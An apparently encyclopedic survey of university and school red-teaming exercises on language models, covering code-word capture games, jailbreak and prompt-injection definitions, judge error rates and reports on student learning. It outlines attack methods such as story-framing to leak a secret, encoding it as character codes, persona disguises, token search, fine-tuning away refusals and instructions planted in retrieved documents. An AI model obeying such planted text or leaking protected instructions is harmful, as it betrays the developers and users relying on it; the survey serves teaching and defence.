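# Classroom red-teaming and jailbreak exercises on language models

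## What students attack and what counts as success

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its faults. In some university and school courses, students red-team a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The target is the model or application that the instructor assigns. Some students type prompts to get a secret or a forbidden reply out of the model. Others retrain a copy of it until it stops refusing requests. What a success shows depends on which safeguard the target had and how somebody checked the reply.

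### Three layers of safeguards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Everything in a chat reaches the model as one text, whether from the developer, the user or a web page that the application fetched. Labels mark where each part came from, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that these labels are conventions and that developers have to train a model to rank one part above another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

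A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output, and developers put safeguards in three places. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further before release, using examples and human ratings, until it declines certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effect is present in every copy. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message, and it differs between applications. Filters are separate programs that check the user's input before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. They range from a list of banned phrases to a second trained model.

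A student who attacks a commercial chat service may face all of these safeguards at once and often cannot tell which one stopped the request. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run locally and retrain, has refusal training at most, so the instructor has to add the other safeguards.

Writers name attacks by the layer they target, though they disagree about where to draw the line. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards, usually refusal training, should block. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application developer's, so it works against the system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. By his definitions, which the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application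 that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. Li teaches the same distinction in *Week 7* of the notes for a security course at the University of Colorado Denver.

Serpa and colleagues instead treat jailbreaking as the part of prompt injection that aims at harmful output. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the company Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of security risks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, also classify jailbreaks as injection. The division by layer is more useful for a class because it keeps students from claiming too much. Extracting a code word shows that a student has beaten a developer's instruction, but it is little evidence of whether the same model would explain how to build a weapon. The distinction doesn't cover filters, since either kind of attack may have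 to get past them.

### From security contests to language models

The red team was originally the side that played the enemy in military war games. Computer security adopted the term, and security teachers had students attack practice systems well before chat models existed. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (2018) describes a university course in which students play an example attack game, then build their own games in small teams and present them at an open day. The "capture the flag" format also comes from security contests. In it, attackers prove they got in by retrieving a planted string, called the flag.

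Chat models removed most of the entry requirements because attackers needed only ordinary language. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 early attackers in December 2022 and January 2023 and found no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and four prompt injection, while other answers included alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, and defined red teaming as limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual work that depends on a shared community and a lot of trial and error.

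The "non-malicious" part calls for some caution because the researchers recruited people who posted their jailbreaks openly, and they concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. "Manual" describes only some of what classes now do.

### Four exercises

In a **code-word game**, the target is a small application made up of a model and a system prompt that contains a secret and an instruction not to reveal it. An attack succeeds if the secret appears in the reply, which a program checks by searching the text. *The Command Paradox* describes a version given to 785 data science students at IIT Madras in November 2025. Each student wrote one prompt to protect a code word and another to extract it, of at most 100 characters each, and a tournament then ran every attack against every defence.

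In a game where players write prompts to protect a secret, a defence that tells the model to give the same reply to everything will almost never leak, but it is useless as an application. Tensor Trust, an online game that Toyer and colleagues describe in *Tensor Trust* (2023), guards against this with an entry condition. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a player's defence consists of an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction, and it counts only if the model answers "access granted" when the correct code is placed between the two instructions. Attackers can win by extraction, which means getting the code, or by hijacking, which means getting the model to answer "access granted" without it.

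**Probing by hand** needs less preparation. Students try to get a chat model, often with its vendor's safeguards in place, to give a reply that it should refuse to give. Instructors who want to avoid dangerous text can forbid the model to say something harmless and have students try to elicit that instead. A person reads the reply to decide whether the attack succeeded, and that judgment isn't independent if the person is the student who wrote the attack.

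With an **automated test set**, students send a fixed list of requests to one or more models instead of holding a conversation. They may apply an attack to each request, and they report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass a stated test for success. HarmBench, a widely used public set, has 400 harmful requests in its test portion. At this scale, students normally use another program to check the responses.

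The list of harmful requests needs checking first. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked through 160 "harmful" requests from a published study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of the ten requests in the political category clearly breached OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not breach it. A model that answers acceptable requests on such a list is wrongly scored as unsafe.

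In the **fine-tuning exercise**, students change the parameters of an open-weight model to try to stop it refusing requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Students send the same requests before and after the training and compare the share refused. The attack changes the model rather than the input, so it is neither a jailbreak nor prompt injection in the sense above. Chouldechova and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis because they need a different set-up. Someone also has to check what the replies contain, because a damaged model may stop refusing but produce nonsense.

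### A code word, scored

Suppose the target is an assistant for a garden shop. Its system prompt contains the code word "marigold" and tells the assistant never to reveal it. A student asks for the word outright and gets a polite refusal. The student then asks for a short story in which the shopkeeper whispers the code word to a customer. The model writes the story and includes the word in the last line. A scoring program converts the reply to lower case, finds "marigold" in it and records a success. If three of ten attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 30%.

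The great advantage of this method is that nobody has to judge the reply, but the program still makes mistakes. If the secret is "marigold" and a student asks which flowers keep aphids away, the model may recommend marigolds, and the program will record a leak that never happened. A student who gets the model to spell the secret backwards scores nothing. The search also needs to ignore capitalisation. *Students hacking LLM prompts*, a blog post by the Madras instructor, shows a defence that confined the model to French haiku about nature. The model replied with a French poem about nature and gave the secret as the closing line, but wrote it as "Placebo", which a case-sensitive search for "placebo" would have missed.

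Serpa and colleagues avoid accidental matches by using a random string of 16 letters and digits as the secret. But they count only exact matches, so they miss encoded, partial and paraphrased leaks. A 2024 contest at the machine-learning security conference SaTML dealt with such leaks by letting attackers submit guesses. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti and colleagues reproduce a chat in which the attacker got the model to output the secret as character codes, which a search for the secret itself would have missed. The attacker decoded them and submitted the right answer.

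According to Serpa and colleagues, a capture shows that the model, at least once, followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction. It does not show that the model would reveal a real password, which further training might protect, nor is it evidence of a jailbreak. A failed attempt shows even less, only that the attacks someone tried did not work.

### When a judge has to decide

Harmful output can't be identified by searching for a fixed string. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. The same kind of rule is sound in a code-word game, where the word is the secret being protected. Searching for stock refusal phrases is not much more reliable, since a reply can omit them and still contain nothing useful.

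The exercise needs a judge, a person or program that labels each attempt a success or failure based on the request and the reply. Judge programs are either classifiers trained for the task or general chat models instructed to grade. Some contests combine methods. In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, where university teams attacked and defended coding assistants, the organisers used both a code-analysis tool and expert human annotators, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara.

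A judge can err by missing a real success or by flagging a harmless reply. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected effect as

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. They imagine two systems that both give way to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates come out at 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The numbers work if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. A class that ranked the two systems would be ranking the judge's mistakes.

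With known error rates one can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classic correction, which statisticians devised for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or one half, which is the correct value. Somebody has to label a sample of replies by hand to learn the error rates for that particular target and attack. When the judge flags harmless replies as often as harmful ones, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

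Judges can differ widely in how many replies they call harmful. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The published precision and recall figures imply that people called about 45% of the replies harmful, a purpose-built classifier about 53%, and three small chat models about 36%, 8% and 3%. The chat models were open models given an untuned grading instruction and tested on a single dataset, so their low figures may be due as much to the instruction's wording as to the models. When Gao added only a sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts.

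*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher result, with judges only slightly better than chance. One of them was the same HarmBench classifier that agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies, but here its accuracy fell as low as 45% on one batch. Part of the gap probably arises because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Of those 6,642 flagged replies, people found 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the preprint swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). A class that scores every reply will see better agreement overall, but the flagged replies make up its success rate, so they are the ones worth reading by hand.

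Both works suggest multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. For Gao's classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. The correction doesn't help when a judge misses most of the harm, because it can only lower the reported rate, in this case from 3% to slightly less.

The number of tries also affects the success rate, even with a perfect judge. Many published rates count a request as a success if any of several tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number that one published attack used. They also sent the 160 requests mentioned above, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The original study had reported 31% success with one try per request.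 Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% with 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes replies more random. The best of the original study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge.

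## What syllabuses and assignment sheets show

Some instructors publish the schedules, assignment sheets and marking schemes for these exercises. The documents range from one line in a calendar to a complete lab with its own software. They are good evidence of what an instructor planned, and they show that courses with similar titles set very different tasks.

### Attack alone, or attack and defence

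*Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) scheduled two attacks for students in DSC 291 at UC San Diego during one week of October 2025. On Tuesday, they were to attack an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. In this attack, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts the pixels slightly to increase that error, and repeats until the classifier picks the wrong category. On Thursday, the students were to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's own assistant.

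The slides for the Thursday class, *Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection* (Wang, 2025), present jailbreaks as the text version of adversarial attacks on images. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker has to search among whole tokens. One method uses calculations inside the model to pick promising replacements, which requires access to its parameters. Attackers without that access can search on a small open-weight model and try the result on a larger one, or have a second language model write the attacks. Wang also asks the class whether an image defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture could work for text, though both hands-on tasks that week are attacks.

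Princeton (2026) set a similar pairing as homework in ECE 432, a security course. In one half, students attack a small image classifier, then complete and run a defence called PatchGuard. In the other half, which has no defence, they try to make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, output a forbidden string that the instructors made up. They write prompts by hand, then run a search that uses the target's parameters, and finally run the same kind of search on a different model and try the results on the target. Since the target and the string stay the same, students can see how much an attacker gains from access to the parameters.

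Other courses also leave out defence. In Cynthia Bailey's winter 2025 assignment for Stanford's CS 121, *Equity and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, groups red-team AI models interactively and also run an automated evaluation. She based the methods on policy proposals that would require such tests for a licence, a voluntary certificate or a government contract. Students must consider whether the tests are practical and what they would miss, so they assess the proposed rules as well as the models. Interactive testing can turn up faults that nobody thought to put on a list, while a fixed list gives a rate that another group can check.

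In Duke University's Hack Your Grade, students try to get the grade they want from a single chatbot that has instructions not to give A's, according to *The assignment was to hack the grader*, OpenAI's interview with the instructor, Brinnae Bent.

The most complete cycle of attack and repair is in Colorado Denver's CSCI 5773. Li gives students a customer-service bot with an administrator's password planted in its system prompt. They write five attacks, record which succeed, add filters and stricter instructions, and repeat the attacks. Attackers then write ten new attacks, and defenders work out why each successful one worked, build a fix, and check that the bot still functions. Li's *Course Overview & Threat Landscape*, from the first week, restricts the techniques to defensive purposes, requires students to report vulnerabilities properly, and lets them collaborate but not submit joint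 work.

Li's sample code, however, puts the password in the first bot's system prompt but not in the secured bot's, so the secured bot can't reveal it even if the filters fail. Removing a secret from the prompt is good practice, but students who credit the filters will learn the wrong lesson. The comparison would be fair if both prompts contained the same password.

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a Portland State University exercise that places a defence outside the model. Students first use an assistant that turns plain-language questions into database commands, and find that a user can get it to delete data. They then use a version that can run only one kind of lookup and accepts only letters and digits in user names. An attacker may still get the model to attempt a deletion, but the surrounding program will not carry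 it out.

George Washington University (GWU) teaches the same lesson to instructors. *Securing AI Systems*, a session at its 2026 summer institute, shifts the focus from whether the model is safe to whether the application around it is. The accompanying lab, *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026), is adapted from one in a GWU course. Participants attack a deliberately weak study and quiz assistant that looks up passages in a small collection of documents. They try to make it leak hidden text, get past its instructions and abuse the document lookup. They also have to explain the failures and reason about defences.

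The National Cheng Kung University platform in Taiwan sets five challenges, each with a flag in the model's instructions. In *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added a filter that checks the player's message for words such as "flag". In three of the challenges, the instructions forbid the model to reveal the flag but also tell it to do so if a condition is met, such as the player guessing the number 17. A player who gets the flag by guessing 17 has followed the rules of the game, so the capture isn't evidence of prompt injection. The instructions in the other two challenges, a translation service and a hidden prompt, forbid disclosure outright.

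Ten teams used the platform for seven hours in a 2024 security contest. Chen and colleagues counted 1,126 queries and report that the platform prevented disclosure in 88.8% of cases, which leaves about 126 leaks. The rate does not show how hard the challenges were, because a team can send many failed queries before it gets a flag, or ask for the same flag again afterward.

| Exercise | Target | Goal | Attack or defence | Handed in | Grading | Conduct rules |
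|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, UC San Diego | Image classifier; TritonGPT | Wrong category; unspecified jailbreak | Attack, with discussion of defences | Nothing listed for either exercise | No separate mark; participation is 5% of the course | None stated |
| Stanford, CS 121 | One or more AI models | Test hypotheses about the models | Attack and automated evaluation | Group presentation | No scheme given | None stated |
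| Li, Colorado Denver | Customer-service bot on a commercial or local model | Password, system prompt, changed behaviour, harmful content | Both | Report on attacks, fixes and trade-offs | Assignments and quizzes make up 60% of the course | Defensive use; proper disclosure; individual submission |
| GWU lab | Study assistant on a self-hosted model | Leak fake markers, bypass instructions, abuse lookup | Attack, with reasoning about defences | Attack log and analysis of causes | 100-point rubric | Limits on help from AI; disclosure of its use |
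| Chen and colleagues, Cheng Kung platform | Models with up to 405 billion parameters | Five flags | Attack | Queries to the platform | Contest, no course mark | None stated |
| Princeton, ECE 432 | Image classifier; small language model | Wrong category; made-up string | Both for images, attack for text | Two notebooks with reflection answers | No weights given | Groups of two only |
| Duke, in OpenAI's interview | Grading chatbot on a commercial model | A high grade | Attack | The chatbot's final grade | That grade is the mark | None stated |

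### Whose system to attack

None of the courses in the table names a consumer chat service as its target. Duke's chatbot uses GPT-4o mini and Li's sample code uses GPT-4, both commercial models, but they run inside small applications that students can attack without affecting anyone else's. This setup requires little more than an account and a short program, and it lets students test a model that a company has trained for public use.

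The drawback is that the company controls the target. It can change or withdraw the model between semesters, so a later class may be unable to repeat earlier results. Its terms also affect whether students may attack the model. Students have no access to the parameters, so they can't run the search that Princeton assigns.

A university's own assistant is a more interesting target for the people who use it, and the university can both permit the exercise and fix the faults students find. But other people rely on a live assistant, and it may have access to documents that students shouldn't read. Wang's schedule and slides don't mention permission from the people who run TritonGPT or a way to report faults to them, though he may have arranged both separately. Students could instead attack a copy of the assistant that contains invented documents, which would avoid most of the risk and be nearly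 as interesting.

With a local model, the instructor controls the whole setup. GWU's lab runs in Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers, and downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters in about three to five minutes. Participants don't need to pay for access to a model. The protective instructions are in the application's prompt templates, so participants can test how well the same instructions work with a different model.

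The main worry about local models is that small ones may be too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters often misinterpreted the constraints, although they give no rates by model size. GWU's default model is far smaller than that, and Princeton's target has only about 1.5 billion parameters. When such a model leaks a secret, the attack may have been clever or the model may be bad at following instructions. A class can separate the two by first sending ordinary questions and counting how often the model breaks its rule.

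A weak target is still useful because students see a failure within one class and can spend the rest of the time on its cause. GWU's organisers made their application weak on purpose. Few instructors have the hardware to run larger models, and the Cheng Kung researchers thank Taiwan's national computing centre for theirs.

### Real or harmless goals

Most of these exercises use a harmless stand-in, such as a flag, a made-up string or, in GWU's case, obviously fake markers in the documents. This keeps scoring simple and lets students show their evidence in class without displaying anything dangerous.

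The drawback of any code word is that students mainly test how reliably the model follows an instruction. This applies to Princeton's notebook too, despite the "Jailbreaking" in its name, because Qwen's developer is unlikely to have trained it to withhold a string that the instructors invented.

The argument for realistic goals is that they can reveal faults students won't find by extracting a password. Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* reports that safeguards tended to focus on explicit harms and miss subtler ones. The exercise also exposed a weakness linked to language, which the organisers take as a sign that protection may be uneven across languages and cultures. Such faults depend on what developers thought to count as harm and whom they tested with.

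Realistic goals need limits, though. Li tells attackers to try to elicit harmful content, among other aims, and doesn't restrict the subject. Students could examine the language problem more safely by asking for advice on the same tenancy dispute in two languages and comparing the replies.

Another design, by Feng and Baker-Robinson, combines a harmless goal with a realistic method of attack. Their students plant a false instruction in a document about a Pokémon character. When a user asks about the character, the assistant retrieves the document, treats the planted text as its own next step and runs a command. The command only fetches the university's home page, but an attacker could use the same route to run a damaging one. I think this is the best of the designs here because students see how an attack reaches a real system and nobody has to produce anything harmful.

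The opening slide of Boston University's 2026 lecture *Safety, Alignment, and Red-Teaming* warns that the material includes real cases of harm, including suicide. It says students may step out and lists crisis services.

### Marks for breaking in or for explaining

Duke's assignment rewards success the most, since the student's mark is whatever grade the chatbot finally gives. In Bent's example, a student who asks for an A might be offered a 75 and, after pushing, a 78. She told OpenAI that the real grade makes students care, that there is no single right answer, and that the format gives her a break from grading. Some students cited their effort or accomplishments, and others asked the bot to take on a different role or process an arithmetic expression that added up to a higher grade.

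These are sensible reasons for a small, playful assignment. But the mark is a poor measure of understanding, because a student can get an A without knowing why the attack worked. Repeated tries also raise the odds of success, so a patient student can earn the same mark as one who understands the attack. The account is an edited interview in a newsletter from the company whose model Bent used, and it doesn't include the distribution of grades.

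A homework assignment from autumn 2025 at National Taiwan University handles some of this better. It appears to mark defence alone. Staff supply ten attacks, one of which is meant to make a translation model add text to its translation, and an automatic judge scores the student's submission against each attack for 1%. Students see eight of the attacks in advance. The other two stay hidden until the homework is over, so a defence that works only against the published attacks gets at most eight of the ten points. Students can submit only five times a day, which makes it harder to succeed by repetition.

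GWU puts more weight on the written account. Its rubric gives 20 points to each of the three attack evaluations, 25 to the analysis of causes and defences, and 15 to documentation, honest evidence and disclosure of AI help. The rubric leaves unclear whether a careful attempt that failed can earn all 20 points for an attack. Such an attempt should be able to, because otherwise students will have a reason to exaggerate weak results.

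Marking explanations takes longer, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. Li's exercise helps check explanations by requiring defenders to build a fix based on their explanation of the failure. If the fix blocks the attack without blocking ordinary questions, that is some evidence for the explanation. However, a filter that matches the exact wording of one attack would also pass, so new attacks from classmates are a better test.

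Students can also have a language model write the explanation. GWU lets participants use AI agents to suggest attacks or criticise an attack log but expects the reasoning and the final code to be their own. The organisers concede that participants could get around these limits.

In a graded course, I'd give a few marks for a successful attack and most of them for the log, the explanation and a tested repair. A contest can reasonably give most of its marks for the attack.

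### How far a syllabus can be trusted

A Boston University course planned a red-teaming exercise for 24 March 2026 but cancelled it because of a timing conflict, according to the course's notes for that week, *Prompt Engineering and Safety*. A count of exercises based only on the original plan would wrongly include it. There was also no lab that week. The remaining written work on the topic was a reflection of 200 to 300 words, graded for completion, and students could choose prompts unrelated to testing a model. The learning objectives still included designing a basic red-teaming protocol.

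Another reason for doubt is that Li allots 15 minutes to the whole lab, which includes at least 15 attacks, two versions of a bot, a contest between attackers and defenders, and a report. Students must have finished it at home or skipped parts of it, but the notes don't show which.

Many syllabuses don't describe the task. UMass' *Trustworthy and Responsible AI* lists a one-week assignment on jailbreaking and prompt injection for October 2025, but it's unclear from the title whether students attacked anything. At Northeastern University, Oprea (2025) spends two classes of *AI Security and Privacy* on these attacks and bases 25% of the grade on assignments, but the syllabus doesn't specify their content. A course can also cover the topic without an exercise. Swarthmore has scheduled jailbreaks and prompt injection for 24 November 2026, with two papers to read and no lab.

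Even a detailed assignment sheet can't show what students learned. That takes evidence from the class itself. These courses also can't show how common the exercises are or which design is typical, because they are only the ones whose instructors put material on the open web, and many others keep theirs behind a login. Most are at American research universities, and some expect considerable preparation. Harvard's graduate course *AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, while the Princeton course assumes no earlier course in machine learning. All of the documents come from universities, so they don't show what schools do.

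## Reports from single classes

A few instructors and researchers have reported what happened in a class as well as what they planned. Five such reports cover a high-school elective, a graduate security module, Duke's grading chatbot, a group of teachers and a large introductory computing course. All five are favourable, but none includes a comparison class that learned the material another way, and most of the evidence is self-reported. It is therefore hard to tell whether attacking a model taught students more than a good lecture would have.

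### Gains in confidence

The fullest account of an attack exercise comes from the Baldwin School, a girls' school in Pennsylvania. Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* describes a project in his own cybersecurity elective, which had 12 students in grades 10 to 12. The project ran from late September to early November 2025. Heverin demonstrated some techniques, and the girls then used a website that gives access to many language models, recording their attempts and the models' responses in a spreadsheet. They first asked outright for a malicious program. Later they disguised the request, for instance by adopting a harmless persona or slipping it in among innocent requests. Heverin calls this prompt injection, but it was jailbreaking in the sense above, because the girls were trying to get past the models' refusals.

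The girls answered ten survey questions about their confidence before and after the project, and Heverin gives the means for three of them. Apparently on a scale of 1 to 5, their mean confidence rose from 1.08 to 4.75 for testing a prompt injection, from 1.00 to 4.75 for describing types of injection that work, and from 1.08 to 4.58 for developing further types.

Heverin says he used paired t-tests, which compare each student's two answers, and he calls the increase significant. He doesn't report a t value, a p value or any measure of how much the answers varied. The omission matters little because the means alone are enough to show significance. If all 12 girls answered on a five-point scale, a mean of 1.08 requires eleven answers of 1 and one of 2. Even if the later answers were spread in the way least favourable to Heverin, t for the first question would be 11, and about 2.2 is enough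 for significance at the usual 5% level. So the gain wasn't a chance fluctuation. But a t-test can't show whether the gain came from attacking models, from the teacher's demonstration or from hearing about the subject for the first time.

The low starting point makes the last explanation plausible. The mean was 1.00, so every girl gave the lowest possible answer, and one wrote that prompt injection was "a new concept". Someone who has just learned what a term means will feel far more able to describe examples than someone who has never heard of it. A single lecture might have produced much of the same increase.

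Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. The girls recorded their attempts in spreadsheets, which could have supplied a better measure. Heverin quotes early and late prompts, and the later ones are clearly more inventive, but he doesn't report what share of attempts succeeded at the start and at the end. Many kinds of attack worked on some of the models, while almost none worked on others, so a girl who happened to spend her time on a weak model could have become very confident without gaining much skill.

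Dominic Wilson describes a graduate module for 16 students in a January 2026 paper in the Journal of Cybersecurity Education Research and Practice, a peer-reviewed journal hosted by Kennesaw State University. He reports that the students spent two weeks attacking a system that looks up documents and passes them to a language model running on local machines. They tried to defeat the model's training and to get private information out of it. They averaged 88% on a knowledge quiz after the module, and 90% reported more confidence.

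Wilson presents these figures as measurable learning outcomes, but his abstract mentions no quiz before the module. Without one, the 88% score shows what the students knew at the end, and some may have known much of it beforehand. The score also depends on how hard the questions were. Wilson calls the work an exploratory case study and an experience report, which is fair for a study of 16 students.

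The 90% figure doesn't fit 16 students, since 14 would be 88% and 15 would be 94%. In a group of 16 or fewer, only nine out of ten rounds to 90%. Perhaps only ten students answered the question, or perhaps Wilson averaged several questions or rounded loosely. The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents. That number matters because, if six students skipped the survey, they may have been the ones who got least out of the module.

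There is even less evidence about Duke's Hack Your Grade. The exercise dates from August 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI Academy (2025) posted a video about it. In OpenAI's published interview, Bent says that students found the assignment fun and novel, and that it helped them think like a hacker and understand the limits of models. She doesn't give the number of students or any survey results. The praise is also hard to weigh because the chatbot's mark counts as the student's own, so students who persuaded it to give them an A have a reason to speak well of the assignment.

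### Answers given to the teacher

Heverin developed the Baldwin course, had taught it for three years, and designed, ran and analysed the project himself. He concedes that a teacher's power over students may have influenced some of the girls' reflections, but argues that the surveys and the students' work help to correct for this. The surveys don't help much, because the girls knew that their teacher was studying whether the project had raised their confidence. The students' work would be a useful check if someone who didn't know them had scored it.

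One early reflection suggests that the girls were writing with their teacher in mind. A student who felt unsure about prompt injection ended her answer with "I'm sorry". Heverin reads this as a sign of the low confidence that girls often have in technical subjects. He may be right, but a student would also write this if she expected her teacher to be disappointed by her answer. A student with that worry would also have reason to report progress later.

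A smaller problem is that Heverin attributes almost the same sentence, about testing many things until something worked and documenting it well, to both Student 3 and Student 10. The two girls may have shared an answer, or he may have mixed up his notes. Either way, the two quotations give only one independent opinion.

He also concludes that this kind of work can narrow the gap in confidence between girls and boys. The class had no boys, so he didn't measure a gap. In a mixed class, the boys' confidence might rise as much as the girls', which would leave the gap unchanged.

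Novelty may also explain enthusiastic answers. An activity that breaks the routine of a course can hold students' attention for a few weeks because it is different, and Duke's students named novelty as part of the appeal. The effect may disappear once every security course has students attack a chatbot. A survey some time after the course would help show whether the interest lasts, but none of the reports describes one. Heverin suggests studying whether such work affects girls' long-term persistence in cybersecurity.

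### Learning about attacks without making any

The students in the largest of the five reports didn't attack a model. Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Prompting*, surveyed students in an introductory problem-solving course at Virginia Tech. Of the 272 students who completed surveys at the beginning and end of the semester, 244 agreed to let the researchers use their answers.

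Security lessons took up only part of the course. In the second week, lectures covered privacy and the limits of models' safeguards, with examples of harmful requests and restricted replies. In the third week, students built a chatbot that imitated a well-known figure in computing, read news reports about lawsuits over chatbots and minors, and considered what a professional code of ethics required. A few weeks later, lectures on software engineering introduced insecure code and prompt injection.

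Both surveys asked students to name the security concerns around language models, and two researchers sorted each answer into one or two of 17 categories. In the first survey, nobody mentioned prompt injection or hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that sound plausible. Both came up in the second, and fewer students said they didn't know. One student who had first answered "I'm not sure" later explained the basic idea of a jailbreak, that certain prompts could bypass a model's guardrails and release information it was supposed to withhold. The student learned this without an attack exercise.

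This weakens the case for crediting Baldwin's gains to the attacks. If lectures and reading can lead students who had never mentioned prompt injection to name it as a risk, they could probably also make students more confident that they can describe it. They may be less effective at teaching students to carry it out. The two reports can't be compared directly, since one measured confidence on a scale and the other collected written answers from older students.

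One problem with Nizamani and colleagues' evidence is that they coded what students mentioned, whether or not the students understood it. In a later answer, one student claimed that a model learns from users' chats through a cache, and that hackers could break into it. The answer is longer and more specific than the student's first one, but the explanation is confused. The researchers also didn't calculate a statistic for how often the two coders agreed. They reported each category as a share of all coded concerns, so a category's share can rise just because students mentioned other concerns less often.

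Students also used AI tools throughout the semester and may have picked up the vocabulary from other lessons, friends or the news. A second class without the security lessons would have shown how much they learned that way.

The researchers count it as a limitation that they ran the final survey at the end of the course and not straight after the lessons. But the delay is an advantage for judging what students remember, because a student who names prompt injection some weeks after the lecture has retained at least the term. A quiz on the last day of a module can't show that.

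### Changes in attitude

Heverin argues that the girls became more concerned about misuse as their skill grew, contrary to the worry that teaching attacks makes students irresponsible. On the survey questions about the risks of successful attacks and about how people are tricked in real life, all the girls rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" confident at the start and "moderately" or "very" confident at the end. But they were rating how well they understood the risks, and someone who understands a risk may still take it.

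The quotations support the claim unevenly. Student 9 was worried and asked, "what if someone with malicious intent is using this stuff?", the kind of concern Heverin describes. Student 5 said the tools were too easy to trick, which is a judgment about the products. Student 1 recognised that a malicious hacker could do harm, then added, "I am very ethical, so everything is okay." Heverin takes this as evidence of maturity, but it could equally be the overconfidence he says the girls avoided.

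His conclusion is more cautious than his results section: only that such teaching "does not always encourage misuse". Thoughtful answers from twelve girls are enough to support that, but they can't establish how students in general behave once they have the skills. Evidence from ordinary hacking courses is less reassuring. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, a book chapter that draws on surveys and logs of malicious activity by students, found a potentially high risk that students would use what they had learned improperly or illegally, though it still recommends teaching attack techniques. It covers computer hacking rather than language models, but logs are better evidence of conduct than students' descriptions of their own ethics.

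*Pedagogical Unforgetting Through Red-Teaming*, a study due to be presented at a conference in April 2026, examines teachers' attitudes. Twenty-five educators did structured exercises in which they provoked AI systems into producing harmful output, then wrote reflections. The study sorts them into three groups. "Guardians" developed safety rules for using AI, "Transformers" redesigned their courses to expose its limits, and "Resistors" kept parts of their teaching free of it. According to the paper, all 25 experienced "pedagogical unforgetting", a renewed connection with educational values that enthusiasm for technology had obscured.

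The same exercise left some teachers wanting to use AI differently and others wanting to keep it out. The abstract doesn't give the size of each group or mention any reflections from before the exercise, so a teacher who resisted AI afterwards may have resisted it all along. The finding that everyone reconnected with their values is hard to test because it covers teachers who reacted in nearly opposite ways. Written reflections can show what teachers intended to do, but a claim that red teaming transforms their practice needs evidence from their later lessons.

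### Attacking compared with defending

The reports show that such a class is practical. One teacher with a website and some spreadsheets can run an attack exercise for beginners in a high school, and the beginners will find attacks that work. They will also notice differences between models, as several Baldwin students did when a technique that worked on one model failed on another. Students come away feeling more capable, and they often enjoy the work.

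It is harder to tell whether students learn more by attacking, and the closest thing to a controlled test predates chat models. Mink's 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, compared two introductory computer security courses, one emphasising attack techniques and the other protection. Both had theoretical and practical parts and covered subjects such as network security and malicious software, but with different exercises.

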